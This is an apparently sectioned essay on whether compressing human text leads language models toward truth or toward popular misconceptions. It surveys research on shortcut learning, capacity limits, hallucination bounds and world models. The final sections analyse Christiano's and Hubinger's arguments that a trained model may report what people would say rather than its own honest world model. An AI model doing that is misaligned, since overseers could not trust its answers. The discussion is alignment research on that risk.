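In another test, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, so a network that read every digit correctly would match the labels only 85% of the time. The images came from two environments with opposite color codes. A column of pixels at the edge of each image held a watermark, one of 50 random patterns used for its environment. A network that had memorized all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then read the label from the color, even when the label was wrong for the digit.

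The researchers estimated each predictor's length by prequential coding. They then trained ordinary networks on datasets of increasing size, and shuffled one feature at a time to see which one the networks' accuracy depended on. In the color test, networks relied on color when the dataset was small and on shape when it was larger. In the watermark test, they relied on shape at intermediate sizes and on the watermarks at larger ones. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the variations. Networks switched to shape with less data when color was less reliable, and needed more data to switch from shape to watermarks when the set of watermarks was larger.

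The agreement is impressive, but the networks had only two hidden layers and the images were tiny. The theory also assumes that each predictor uses a separate set of features, whereas text is full of overlapping cues that each help a little. Because of this assumption, the theory predicts sudden switches where the networks changed gradually.

Marty and colleagues don't discuss misconceptions, so this is an inference from their result. The flipped labels are in effect false statements about the digits, and a network past the second crossover predicts them better than a network that classifies every digit correctly. In human text, communities of writers resemble the environments, and their vocabulary and style resemble the watermarks. Suppose that describing how to recognize a forum's posts and which false things its members believe takes 2,000 bits and saves 0.05 bits per token of those posts.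 The crossover then comes at 40,000 tokens, or a few hundred posts. A model trained on trillions of tokens is far past that point for a great many communities.

The parallel isn't exact, because the networks stopped relying on shape when color and watermark together were enough, whereas a forum's posts still mention real places, people and dates. The forum's errors may also be departures from the truth, as the forgetful pupils' answers were. More data should therefore lead a model to learn each community's errors alongside the true account, without replacing it. But more data also makes the model better at giving a community's false answer in that community's style, so we can't expect more data alone to make its predictions more truthful. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the data can keep a network relying on the robust feature, but this would be a poor remedy for text because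 a smaller corpus would also leave out rare truths.

### The best model of a given size

A language model may be too small to hold everything that would shorten the description. Kolmogorov's structure function describes what the best model of a limited size can do. For data X and a limit of c bits on the model, it is

h_X(c) = min { −log₂ P_M(X) : K(M) ≤ c },

the shortest code length for the data under any model M whose own description takes at most c bits.

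In the earlier example, 100 pupils gave 100,000 multiplication answers, and ten of the pupils always forgot to carry. Without a model, the answers take about 1.3 million bits to encode. A model limited to 1,000 bits can include the multiplication rule, which reduces the answers to about 177,000 bits. With 1,200 bits, the model can also include the dropped-carry rule, and the answers take 46,900 bits. With 1,250 bits, it can also list the ten pupils, which leaves almost nothing to encode. The model includes the correct rule first only because 90% of the answers follow it. If 90% of the answers had dropped the carry, a model limited to 1,000 bits would contain only the false rule.

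Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, use the structure function to explain what language models learn as they grow. Models learn grammar first, because it helps with every sentence, then widely repeated facts, then rarer ones, and finally random details such as which of several equivalent phrasings a writer chose. Memorizing random details saves only one bit in the encoded data for each bit it adds to the model, so it doesn't shorten the total description.

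Pan and colleagues treat each sentence as a fact expressed through some rule of syntax. The syntax has a fixed size, but the number of facts is unlimited. The frequencies of facts follow a power law, so a few facts are very common and most are rare. With N sentences of training data, the avoidable loss per sentence is at most on the order of 1/N for syntax and 1/N^(1−α) for facts, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when more of the text concerns rare facts. Models should therefore learn syntax quickly and keep learning facts for a long time.

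They also prove that a model of limited size should leave out facts below a certain frequency. Each bit of capacity used to store a fact that appears f times saves about f bits of data. Without a size limit, almost any fact that appeared more than once or twice would be worth storing, but in a limited model a fact has to save more per bit than whatever else could fill the same space.

In an experiment with invented biographies, a model with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, however many times it went through the data. Larger models learned rarer facts. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models on real web text and tested them with PopQA, a set of questions, many about obscure facts.

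### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity by training models on invented biographies whose information content they knew exactly. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Reducing the parameters to 8 bits each did not change capacity, but reducing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

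Morris and colleagues measured capacity with random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower figure, between 0.78 and 0.83, for small transformers that memorized random labels. The figure evidently depends on the task and the network, so 2 bits per parameter is only a rough guide.

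By that guide, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. If a popular misconception takes 60 bits, 100,000 of them take 6 million bits, or about 0.04% of the model's capacity. A large model therefore has enough room to store common myths.

Limited capacity does stop models from memorizing most of their training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model mentioned above can hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. In experiments with real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorized particular passages until their capacity was full, then began to replace them with general patterns. This helps the compression argument because a true theory is a general pattern, but a misconception that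 appears in thousands of places is one too.

Junk text in the training data can reduce how much useful information a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text, models that met each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful information as they did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Putting a special token at the start of every useful passage, much as a web page's address might precede its text, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one, though nobody told the models what the token meant. A model can apparently learn which sources to store more information from, as well as which to rely on when two sources conflict.

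### Abrupt thresholds

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model can go suddenly from learning almost none of a set of facts to learning most of them as their share of the training data rises. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text in various proportions and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the mixture, but about 80% of the facts in them when they made up 40%. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from them at 20%, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

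Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who chooses the items with the most value for their weight. Below the threshold, using capacity for web text reduces the loss more than using it for the biographies, and above the threshold the reverse is true. Whether the model learns a fact depends on how large a share of the text mentions it, not on how many times it appears in training overall, which is why longer training barely helped.

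If the loss on web text falls as 1/M^α, where M is model size, the theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). The predicted exponent was 1.28 and the measured one was 1.15. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. A threshold of this kind might also explain why only the largest of Krestnikov's four original models preferred correct solutions to random errors, though nobody has tested this.

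The knapsack account implies that a model can learn more facts when some are removed from its training data, and Gu and colleagues confirmed this. With one mixture, a model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When they discarded 44% of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, the model got 40% of all the facts right, counting those in the discarded biographies. When they discarded only 37.5%, accuracy was almost zero again.

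Thresholds in model size and data frequency apply to rules too. Gu and colleagues replaced every document containing the word "slope" in a mathematics corpus with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. The rule is very short and gives the answer to millions of possible questions, but models still failed to learn it when they were too small or when the examples made up too little of the text. A short description isn't enough for a model to learn a rule if the rule helps with only one rare kind of passage.

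### Facts that nothing else predicts

Some truths are impossible to learn, however large the model is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Its main result uses the singleton rate, the share of such facts in the training data that appear exactly once. Alan Turing showed that this share estimates how often a new question will be about someone whose birthday never appeared in the data.

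For those people, the model can only guess among 365 dates. Kalai and colleagues prove that its error rate must be at least the singleton rate, apart from small corrections. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, it should get at least 20% wrong. This holds even if every statement in the training text is correct. The proof assumes the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. The training loss encourages this. A model could avoid the errors by answering "I don't know" far more often than its training text does, but then it would not be calibrated.

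A compressor that has learned the multiplication rule could produce right answers that appeared nowhere in the data, but no rule would let it work out a missing birthday. It can recover truths missing from its text only if something else in the text predicts them. Kalai and colleagues treat popular misconceptions as a separate problem, which they call "garbage in, garbage out".

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found a similar division between rules and arbitrary facts in real models. Its test has 1,400 questions, many about facts such as the year a minor museum opened or the specialty of a little-known computer scientist. Across 93 models with downloadable weights, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. On standard benchmarks, though, a 7-billion-parameter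 model from 2026 can match one from 2023 with ten times as many parameters. Developers have evidently found ways to fit more skill into a model of a given size, but not more arbitrary facts.

Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which probably makes the trend with model size look neater than it is. This filter seems less likely to hide an improvement over time.

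For better-known facts, storage may no longer be the main limit. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts it tested. They still failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered directly, and 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Less popular facts were harder to recall even when the model had stored them.

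### Why checkpoints swing between truth and plausibility

Competition for capacity is also how Wen and colleagues explain why OLMo 3 alternated between labeling what is true and labeling what sounds true. They found the same swings in Apertus, another model family with public checkpoints, and suggest that the text in each stretch of training may determine whether the model follows the deeper or the shallower pattern.

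In one test, the prompt gave examples of simple subtraction problems whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a model could answer the next problem either by continuing the count or by subtracting. OLMo 3 32B subtracted in 81% of cases after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

Wen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Noisy measurement.** The same checkpoints scored steadily on ten ordinary datasets. The swings also remained when the researchers compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers instead of counting right answers.
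- **Unstable optimization.** One further training step hardly changed the model's answers, even with a very large step size. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.
- **Too little training.** The models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard rule recommends for their size.

Ruling these out doesn't establish the capacity explanation, but two other findings support it. Larger models followed the deeper pattern more often. And a checkpoint kept doing the sum when the researchers continued training it on text from stretches that had favored doing the sum. Text from stretches that had favored counting had the opposite effect, and with randomly chosen text the swings continued. But this was a small experiment on subtraction, and nobody has repeated it with true and plausible claims.

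Some of the evidence is less favorable. Wen and colleagues found that larger models had no advantage over smaller ones that had used the same amount of computation. A checkpoint that did well on one dataset also often did badly on another, so models don't seem to switch between deep and shallow generalization on all datasets at once. By one measure of complexity, some checkpoints that generalized well had simple internal activity and others had complex activity.

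### Which truths are worth storing

A limit on capacity changes the result for the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. With the earlier figures, storing the myth saves about 3,300 bits for each bit of storage, while storing the correct claim saves at most about 33. If a model could save 500 bits per bit by storing other things, which is roughly the threshold for Pan and colleagues' 7.2-million-parameter model, it should store the myth but not the correct claim.

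General knowledge can make the correct claim about knuckles short enough to be worth storing. Suppose an accurate account of how joints work takes 5,000 bits and saves a tenth of a bit on each of 100 million tokens of medical writing. That saves 2,000 bits for each bit stored, so the model should include the account. Given that account, the correct claim might take only three more bits instead of 60. It would then save up to about 670 bits for each bit stored, which is enough to include it too, even though only 100 people ever stated it.

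A compressor is therefore most likely to contain true general rules that help with many kinds of text, along with any rarer truths that follow from them. It is less likely to contain a rare fact that doesn't follow from those rules. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) finds that frequent knowledge tends to suppress related but less frequent knowledge when a model writes, so a model may repeat a common myth even if it has stored the rare fact that contradicts it.

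False theories benefit from generality in the same way if enough writers rely on them. Larger models can store facts that save less per bit of capacity, including many more rare corrections. But at any given size, a common myth is worth storing before an isolated correction that few people have written down.

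## Whether training finds the shortest description, and whether the shortest is true

Calculations about which claims are worth storing describe an ideal compressor. They apply to a trained network only if training finds short descriptions, which is the second premise of the compression argument. The argument also assumes that when two accounts predict the same text equally well, the shorter one is more likely to be true.

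### The choice of reference computer

Switching to another universal computer changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. The second computer can run the first one's programs through an interpreter, so the constant is no larger than the interpreter. For a trillion tokens of text, an interpreter of 10,000 bits hardly matters. But the myth about cracking knuckles took only 60 bits to store, so a constant much smaller than 10,000 bits could change whether the myth or a rival claim has the shorter description.

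Suppose one computer has a built-in instruction that multiplies correctly, and another has one that multiplies without carrying. On the first, the true rule takes a few bits and the dropped-carry rule takes about 200 more. On the second, the figures are reversed. Enough data can overcome this difference. If the true rule saves 13 bits on each correct answer that depends on carrying, 16 such answers save 208 bits, which makes the rule worth adding on either computer. But if two accounts fit everything written so far equally well, more text of the same sort doesn't help, and the choice of computer determines which is shorter.

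In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman calls a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Until that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "All emeralds are grue" only because English has a short word for green. In a language where "grue" was a basic word, green would need the longer definition.

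A neural network's architecture, tokenizer and training procedure together act as its reference computer. No one seems to have measured how many bits the choice of reference computer adds to the description of a particular belief.

### Evidence that networks favor simple patterns

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that gives more weight to shorter programs. The weight of a text x is

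M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program that is 10 bits shorter counts about 1,000 times as much. Dividing the weight of x plus a next symbol by the weight of x gives the probability of that symbol. Nobody can compute M exactly, since that would require running every program.

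Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that training a language model approximates this ideal. They build a program from the model's parameters, an arithmetic code for x, and a random seed for generating the continuation. Lower loss shortens the code, which brings the combined weight of such programs closer to M(x).

However, Wan and Mei treat the trained weights as part of the reference computer, so the weights add nothing to the program's length. For Chinchilla, this would move about 1.1 trillion bits into the "constant", including those that encode myths. The proof also doesn't limit how far below M(x) the approximation remains. The same construction would work with gzip, though the approximation would be worse. Their experiments concern how to choose examples for a prompt, and don't test whether training finds short programs.

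Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They wrote formulas using only the number 2, the position i in a sequence, addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i generates 0, 3, 8, 15. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that generates it, and found that the probability GPT-3 assigned to sequences fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. The largest version assigned simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights generated repetitive sequences far more often than chance would predict, so some of the preference for simplicity must come from the architecture.

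This gives the second premise some support, but the simplest of these sequences just repeat themselves. A preference for repetition doesn't favor truth, because a myth that thousands of people state in the same words is also repetitive. The result that Krestnikov withdrew would have supported the argument much more directly, since it seemed to show that networks favor the shorter of two rival systems of rules.

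### Short rules and short lists

The standard reason to expect a short rule to keep working on new data is that there are few short rules, so a bad one is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. At most 2^k rules have k-bit descriptions. A rule with an error rate of q fits n examples with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one k-bit rule this bad or worse fits them all is at most 2^k(1 − q)^n. For 20-bit rules, 2,000 examples and an error rate of 1%, that chance is at most about 0.2%. A 20-bit rule that fits all 2,000 examples is therefore very likely to be right at least 99% of the time on new examples from the same source.

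The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that this calculation depends only on the number of candidates. One could number every possible rule and consider only those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. Most of these rules are extremely long programs; the one for m = 7 takes about 2.3 million bits. But with 2,000 examples there are only about 300 candidates, so the guarantee is even stronger than for the million or so 20-bit rules.

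These rules arguably do have short descriptions, since "rule number 7^(7^7)" takes very few bits, but Shalizi points out that an equally small random set of rules would work just as well. Anyone who picked such a set in advance could also design a computer that gave its members short codes. In this sense, a short rule is just one that was on a short list before anyone looked at the data.

Shalizi also argues that the bounds only cover prediction, while Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simplest theory that fits the evidence, is meant to find the true theory. A model known to be wrong can predict better than the correct one if the correct one needs more data to fit. The bounds therefore don't explain why choosing the simplest theory should lead to the truth more reliably than following an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the theory with the fewest letter e's.

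*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a learner that always chooses the shortest rule can miss the true one. The paper studies nested calculations in which a model writes all its intermediate steps in one long sequence. If the result of an inner step happens to equal the final answer throughout the training data, copying that result can be a shorter rule than doing the calculation, and when it is, the learner copies. It gets new problems from the same source right, as the bound implies, but fails when the coincidence no longer holds. In the experiments, models that could see the whole sequence failed on sequences only modestly longer than those in training, while models that saw only the current subproblem remained accurate on much longer ones.

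Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, recommends choosing the hypothesis that fits the data while ruling out the fewest possibilities. In a small test on binary addition, this method found the full rule in 68% of trials when given 14 of the 16 possible examples, while choosing the shortest hypothesis found it in 24%. With six examples, the two methods did about equally well. But Bennett's proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that such assumptions don't fit the real world, where most data are highly compressible.

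### Simple but not short

A neural network's parameters don't all need to be equally precise. Suppose changing one parameter by w adds w² to the loss on each example. With a million examples, the change has to stay below about 1/1,000 to keep the total added loss below 1, so the parameter needs about 10 bits of precision. If the added loss is w⁴ instead, a change of about 1/32 is acceptable, and 5 bits are enough. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, treats the network with the w⁴ loss as simpler, even though both networks have the same number of parameters.

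*Simple versus Short*, a forum post, applies the theory to a computer that occasionally misreads a symbol of its own program. If the program can recover from the misreading, that symbol adds less to the program's complexity. Bayesian learning therefore favors a program that corrects its own errors over one of the same length and accuracy that doesn't. A program can correct errors by repeating a calculation several times and taking a majority vote, which makes it slower.

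According to the post, nobody knows whether training a neural network favors error correction, or how closely such training resembles Bayesian learning. Counting only the precision that each parameter needs, as in the example with w² and w⁴, may also restore the link with description length. In the comments, the author guesses that the real biases of networks are much more complex than a preference for short descriptions. Robustness is no better a sign of truth than shortness, because a network can store a false rule as robustly as a true one.

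### Theories that take too long to run

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters does about 14 billion operations. Goldblum and colleagues note that such a limit rules out many short algorithms that would generalize well. The basic equations of quantum mechanics fit on a page and in principle explain why iron rusts, but deriving rust from them would take far more than 14 billion operations. To predict the next word about a rusty gate, the model needs a rule about iron and water, and it needs thousands of similar rules for other subjects. Together these rules are much longer than the equations, but the model can apply them within its computation limit.

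Finzi and colleagues define a version of the two-part code that takes this into account. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and the second term is the average code length of the data X. They call the length of the chosen program the epiplexity of the data. It measures how much structure an observer with that much computing time can learn. The second term covers whatever still looks random to that observer.

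Finzi and colleagues tested the effect of the limit with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell's new state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbors, so 8 bits specify the rule. They trained transformers to predict the row after many steps. Models that predicted the final row directly seem to have learned which patterns move along the row and what happens when they collide. As the computing budget grew, the total description length gradually fell, but the estimated epiplexity at first rose because the models were learning more of these patterns. Above a certain budget, models that worked out the intermediate rows suddenly did better, and both measures dropped sharply. These models had probably learned to apply the short rule repeatedly.

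With enough computation, the short true account gave the best compression. But Finzi and colleagues expect such cases to be uncommon. They think that for natural data and realistic budgets, more computation will usually reveal more structure to learn. A program that simulated the laws of physics might be shorter than any language model, but it would take too much computation for anyone to run.

The rules that a limited predictor uses instead may well be true, like the rule about rust, but false rules can also take little compute. For example, moving things don't need a constant push to keep moving, but a predictor that assumes they do can still predict most everyday stories about carts and balls without calculating friction.

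Predicting data can take much more computation than generating it. In another of their experiments, a program applied a few steps of a different automaton to a row of 32 cells, then revealed the result and all but h of the original cells. Generating the result was easy, but the computation needed to predict it well grew exponentially with h, because the model had to infer the hidden cells. Similarly, a description of the world plus people's errors could be a short description of how human writing is generated and still be hard to use for prediction. A model would have to work backwards from a few paragraphs to what the author had seen and misunderstood.

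### A transformer trained on planetary orbits

Planetary motion is a useful test because one short law accounts for a huge number of observations. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, totaling 20 billion tokens. Each system was a sequence of positions for up to ten planets. The data contained no misconceptions. In new solar systems, the model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

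To test whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers trained it further on a small sample of gravitational forces and had it predict the rest. A model that already used forces to predict orbits should do this well. Given 1% of the forces in our solar system, this one predicted the others poorly.

The researchers then repeated the test with 10,000 simulated solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the model's answers. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula in each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the researchers applied the same search to a simple method that had access to the true physical state, the search found Newton's law all five times.

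Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly on a small version of the test, in which the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in their training text, so a model can store a law without applying it where it would help. Newer models may do better.

The study shows that a network can predict true data extremely well without learning the law that generated them. But Newton's law may not have shortened the description of these data. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, and Johannes Kepler had already worked out the geometry that fully describes such orbits before Newton. A law of force would shorten the description only if the data also included something that ellipses don't predict, such as one planet disturbing another.

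*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for the failure. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it never learned this well enough to calculate distances accurately. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that the model would learn to recover from small errors. All their simulated planets orbited the same sun, which made the problem easier.

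When the model was given 100 past positions, linear probes could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but could read the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The second result isn't very surprising, because two positions give the planet's approximate velocity, so the model only has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force.

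The model that saw 100 positions predicted orbits better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. To get a model that used Newton's theory, Liu and colleagues had to withhold information and accept less accurate predictions. This counts against the idea that lower loss leads to deeper theories. But Kepler's ellipses are also true of these orbits, so the result isn't evidence that networks favor false theories.

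### Board positions in Othello

Research on the board game Othello better supports the idea that predicting text can produce a world model. Two players take turns placing pieces on an 8-by-8 board, and a game transcript lists only the squares they chose. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on these transcripts and reported in *Emergent World Representations* (2023) that probes could recover the whole board from the model's internal activity. When they edited that activity to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that even linear probes could recover the board if each piece was labeled as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

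The network had therefore inferred facts that its training text never stated. It is less clear how it did so. A 2024 forum post examined its internal computations and described them as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules instead of one general procedure for updating the board.

Vafa and colleagues also trained several types of network on Othello. The networks' top predictions were legal moves more than 99% of the time. The researchers then gave them small sets of made-up yes-or-no labels that depended only on the board, and checked whether they gave the same answer for identical boards reached by different moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, the transformer scored 0.70, no better than one that had never seen an Othello game. But when the transformer had to learn a more natural task, telling which color had more pieces on the board, its accuracy was 96%, compared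 with 75% without the Othello training. So it had evidently learned a lot about the board, even though it didn't rely on the board consistently.

The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to write out the board, it often got some pieces wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. Predicting the next move requires only the legal moves, and a transformer can reread the whole transcript later, so it needn't keep track of differences that don't matter yet. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* that language models retain only the information in their training data that is relevant to their objective. If so, a language model doesn't need to distinguish between two states of the world that would lead people to write the same things.

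### Describing text and describing the world

Even Solomonoff's ideal predictor would have this limitation. If a text comes from any computable probability distribution μ, the predictor's expected squared errors add up to at most (ln 2)/2 × K(μ) plus a constant, however long the text is, so its errors must shrink towards zero. But μ describes how likely people are to write something, not how likely it is to be true. Like any good compressor, the predictor would therefore learn to give the knuckle myth a probability that matches how often people write it.

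A mistake in one text may conflict with something in another, but an omission may leave no trace. Suppose researchers run 40 trials of a useless drug, and each trial has a 5% chance of a positive result by luck. On average, two trials will be positive. If the researchers publish only those two, both reports can be entirely accurate, so the training text contains no error that a model could detect.

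The model may have learned from other text that researchers in this field publish only positive results. It can then predict that any published trial will be positive, so encoding the result takes no bits, whether or not the drug works. The number of reports might be a clue, since an effective drug would probably have more positive trials, but only if the model also had information about how many trials were run. Otherwise, a short description of the published reports can leave open whether the drug works, and the 38 results that would help settle the question aren't in the text.

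## From an accurate world model to truthful answers

Suppose the 38 unpublished trials did appear in the training text, and a model had inferred from them that the drug is useless. If most doctors still believed in the drug, the next doctor would probably write that it works. A model that only predicts text would therefore output that wrong answer, even though it represents internally that the drug is useless.

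### What a perfect predictor would write

A perfect predictor of human writing reproduces human errors as often as people writing in that context would make them. It averages over the kinds of people who might be writing, so whether an answer is true affects the prediction only if it affects what those people write. An accurate world model still helps, because a model that represents a drug as useless can predict that the next careful review of it will be negative, but this is also a prediction about what someone will write.

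Giving the correct answer a higher probability than its frequency in the text lengthens the code, as in the example of Canberra and Sydney. If 80% of writers in some context give a popular false answer, a perfect predictor assigns that answer a probability of 80%. Sampling from the predictor in that context then produces the false answer 80% of the time, and always taking its most probable answer produces it every time.

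The wording of a question can change these proportions. The largest GPT-3 said that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) suggests that the same model might call this a superstition if someone asked whether it was true, because text that asks whether the claim is true usually denies it. Adding "tell me the truth" to a prompt might help for a similar reason. It might also backfire, since people tend to use the phrase when they suspect a lie, so lies may follow it more often than usual.

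### Two models that fit the same answers

Besides relying on wording, developers train assistants on questions with approved answers. In 2021 Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), asked whether this would produce honest answers to questions that people can't answer. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the simplest version, in which developers train the model on questions that people answer reliably and hope it stays honest on harder ones. For instance, an AI that manages money might buy a stock because it has inferred from executives' meetings that a merger is coming. Christiano would want it to report both the merger and the meetings when asked.

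Two kinds of model would fit the training answers. Both work out what is happening. The intended model then translates it into language, while the instrumental model predicts what the people who wrote the training answers would say. The two give different answers only where those people are mistaken or deceived.

Christiano made up some code lengths to compare the two:

| Part | Intended model (bits) | Instrumental model (bits) |
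|---|---|---|
| World model, including how people behave | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Translation from the world model into language | 10,000 | – |
| Instruction to output what a person would say | – | 1,000 |

The translation is long because it has to specify what words mean in terms of the model's own concepts, and much of that mapping is arbitrary. The instrumental model can instead treat the question as a string of characters and look up how a person would respond to it. The difference of 9,000 bits is less than a hundred-millionth of the total, but it is decisive if both models fit the data equally well and each extra bit halves a model's weight, as in Solomonoff's predictor.

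A language model may not even need the 1,000 bits, because it already predicts what people would say. This is a serious problem for the compression argument's strongest conclusion, that the model states the truth. A world model helps predict what people write, so the shortest description includes one. An honest translation of that world model adds to L(M), the length of the model, but doesn't reduce L(D|M), the length of the encoded text, if the model already predicts people as well as it can. The shortest description would therefore leave out the honest translation, and the saving from an accurate world model is just as good a reason to expect the model to report human opinion.

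An honest translator might need very few extra bits, because it could reuse the understanding of language that the people in the world model already have. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, thinks this is quite plausible. But in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which he wrote in 2021 after working with Christiano on the problem, he gives two cases where it fails. If the model represents people as collections of neurons, there may be no easy way to extract the meanings of words. If it represents them as reasoning in language and making mistakes, the simplest way to reuse their understanding may also copy the mistakes, so that the translator answers exactly as people do.

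Errors in the approved answers also favor the instrumental model, which can predict them. If the intended model gives a mistaken answer a probability of 1%, encoding that answer takes 6.6 bits. Even if the intended model were 1,000 bits shorter than the instrumental one, about 150 such mistakes would cancel its advantage. In the comments on his post, Christiano suggests training on comparisons instead, and penalizing an answer only if it is unambiguously worse than another. An honest answer would then not be penalized for differing from the one a person would have written, unless that person is confident and wrong.

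### Making honesty pay for itself

Christiano also proposed a way to remove the instrumental model's advantage. The intended model describes language twice, once in its translator and once in its description of people. He wanted to describe it only once, by using the honest translation to shorten the description of people. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model two outputs that share one world model. One output gives honest answers, and the other predicts what people would say.
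2. Specify both outputs and about half of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions.
3. Choose a set of questions that people answer correctly.
4. Fill in the rest of the world model, but consider only versions in which the two outputs agree on those questions.

The fourth step saves bits because most conceivable descriptions of people have them using words wrongly. If only one description in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ has them using words correctly, requiring the outputs to agree saves 10,000 bits. Let N be the length of the world model. The first half and the two outputs take N/2 + 11,000 bits, and the second half takes N/2 − 10,000. The total is N + 1,000, the same as for the instrumental model.

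This is the compression argument applied to language. People mostly use words correctly, so a description of correct usage shortens the description of people. As with the two answer sheets, however, the reduction only offsets the length of the added description, and Christiano didn't expect the total to be shorter.

To break the tie, he suggested adding questions that people often get wrong at first but get right with more cameras, more people and help from AI. A model that predicts people's hasty answers would no longer fit the data. A model that predicts the answers from this more careful process would fit, but if it takes 2,000 bits instead of 1,000, the honest model is now 1,000 bits shorter. This works only if the careful process makes no mistakes that a model could predict.

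An ordinary preference for short programs wouldn't be enough to produce this solution. A program that stored only the compressed description of people would have to search for a matching version every time it ran, which would be far too slow. Christiano's method does the search during training instead.

### Hubinger's objections

Hubinger's analysis shows that the agreement requirement can save bits in ways unrelated to honesty. In effect, a model can impose any condition on the second half of its description, and this adds only the bits needed to state the condition.

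One such condition is that the world model be logically consistent. An instrumental model could also use this condition to shorten its description. An honest model could impose both conditions, but if they rule out many of the same possibilities, their savings overlap and no longer offset the bits needed to specify the honest translation. Hubinger calls this the composition problem. The method also has to specify which parts of the model belong in the first half, and he had no satisfactory way to do this without adding bits.

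The most damaging condition would require the model's second half to correctly predict one part of each training input from another. This would determine most of the world model, probably including how people use language, while adding almost nothing to the description length. The honest translation would then be unable to shorten the description any further.

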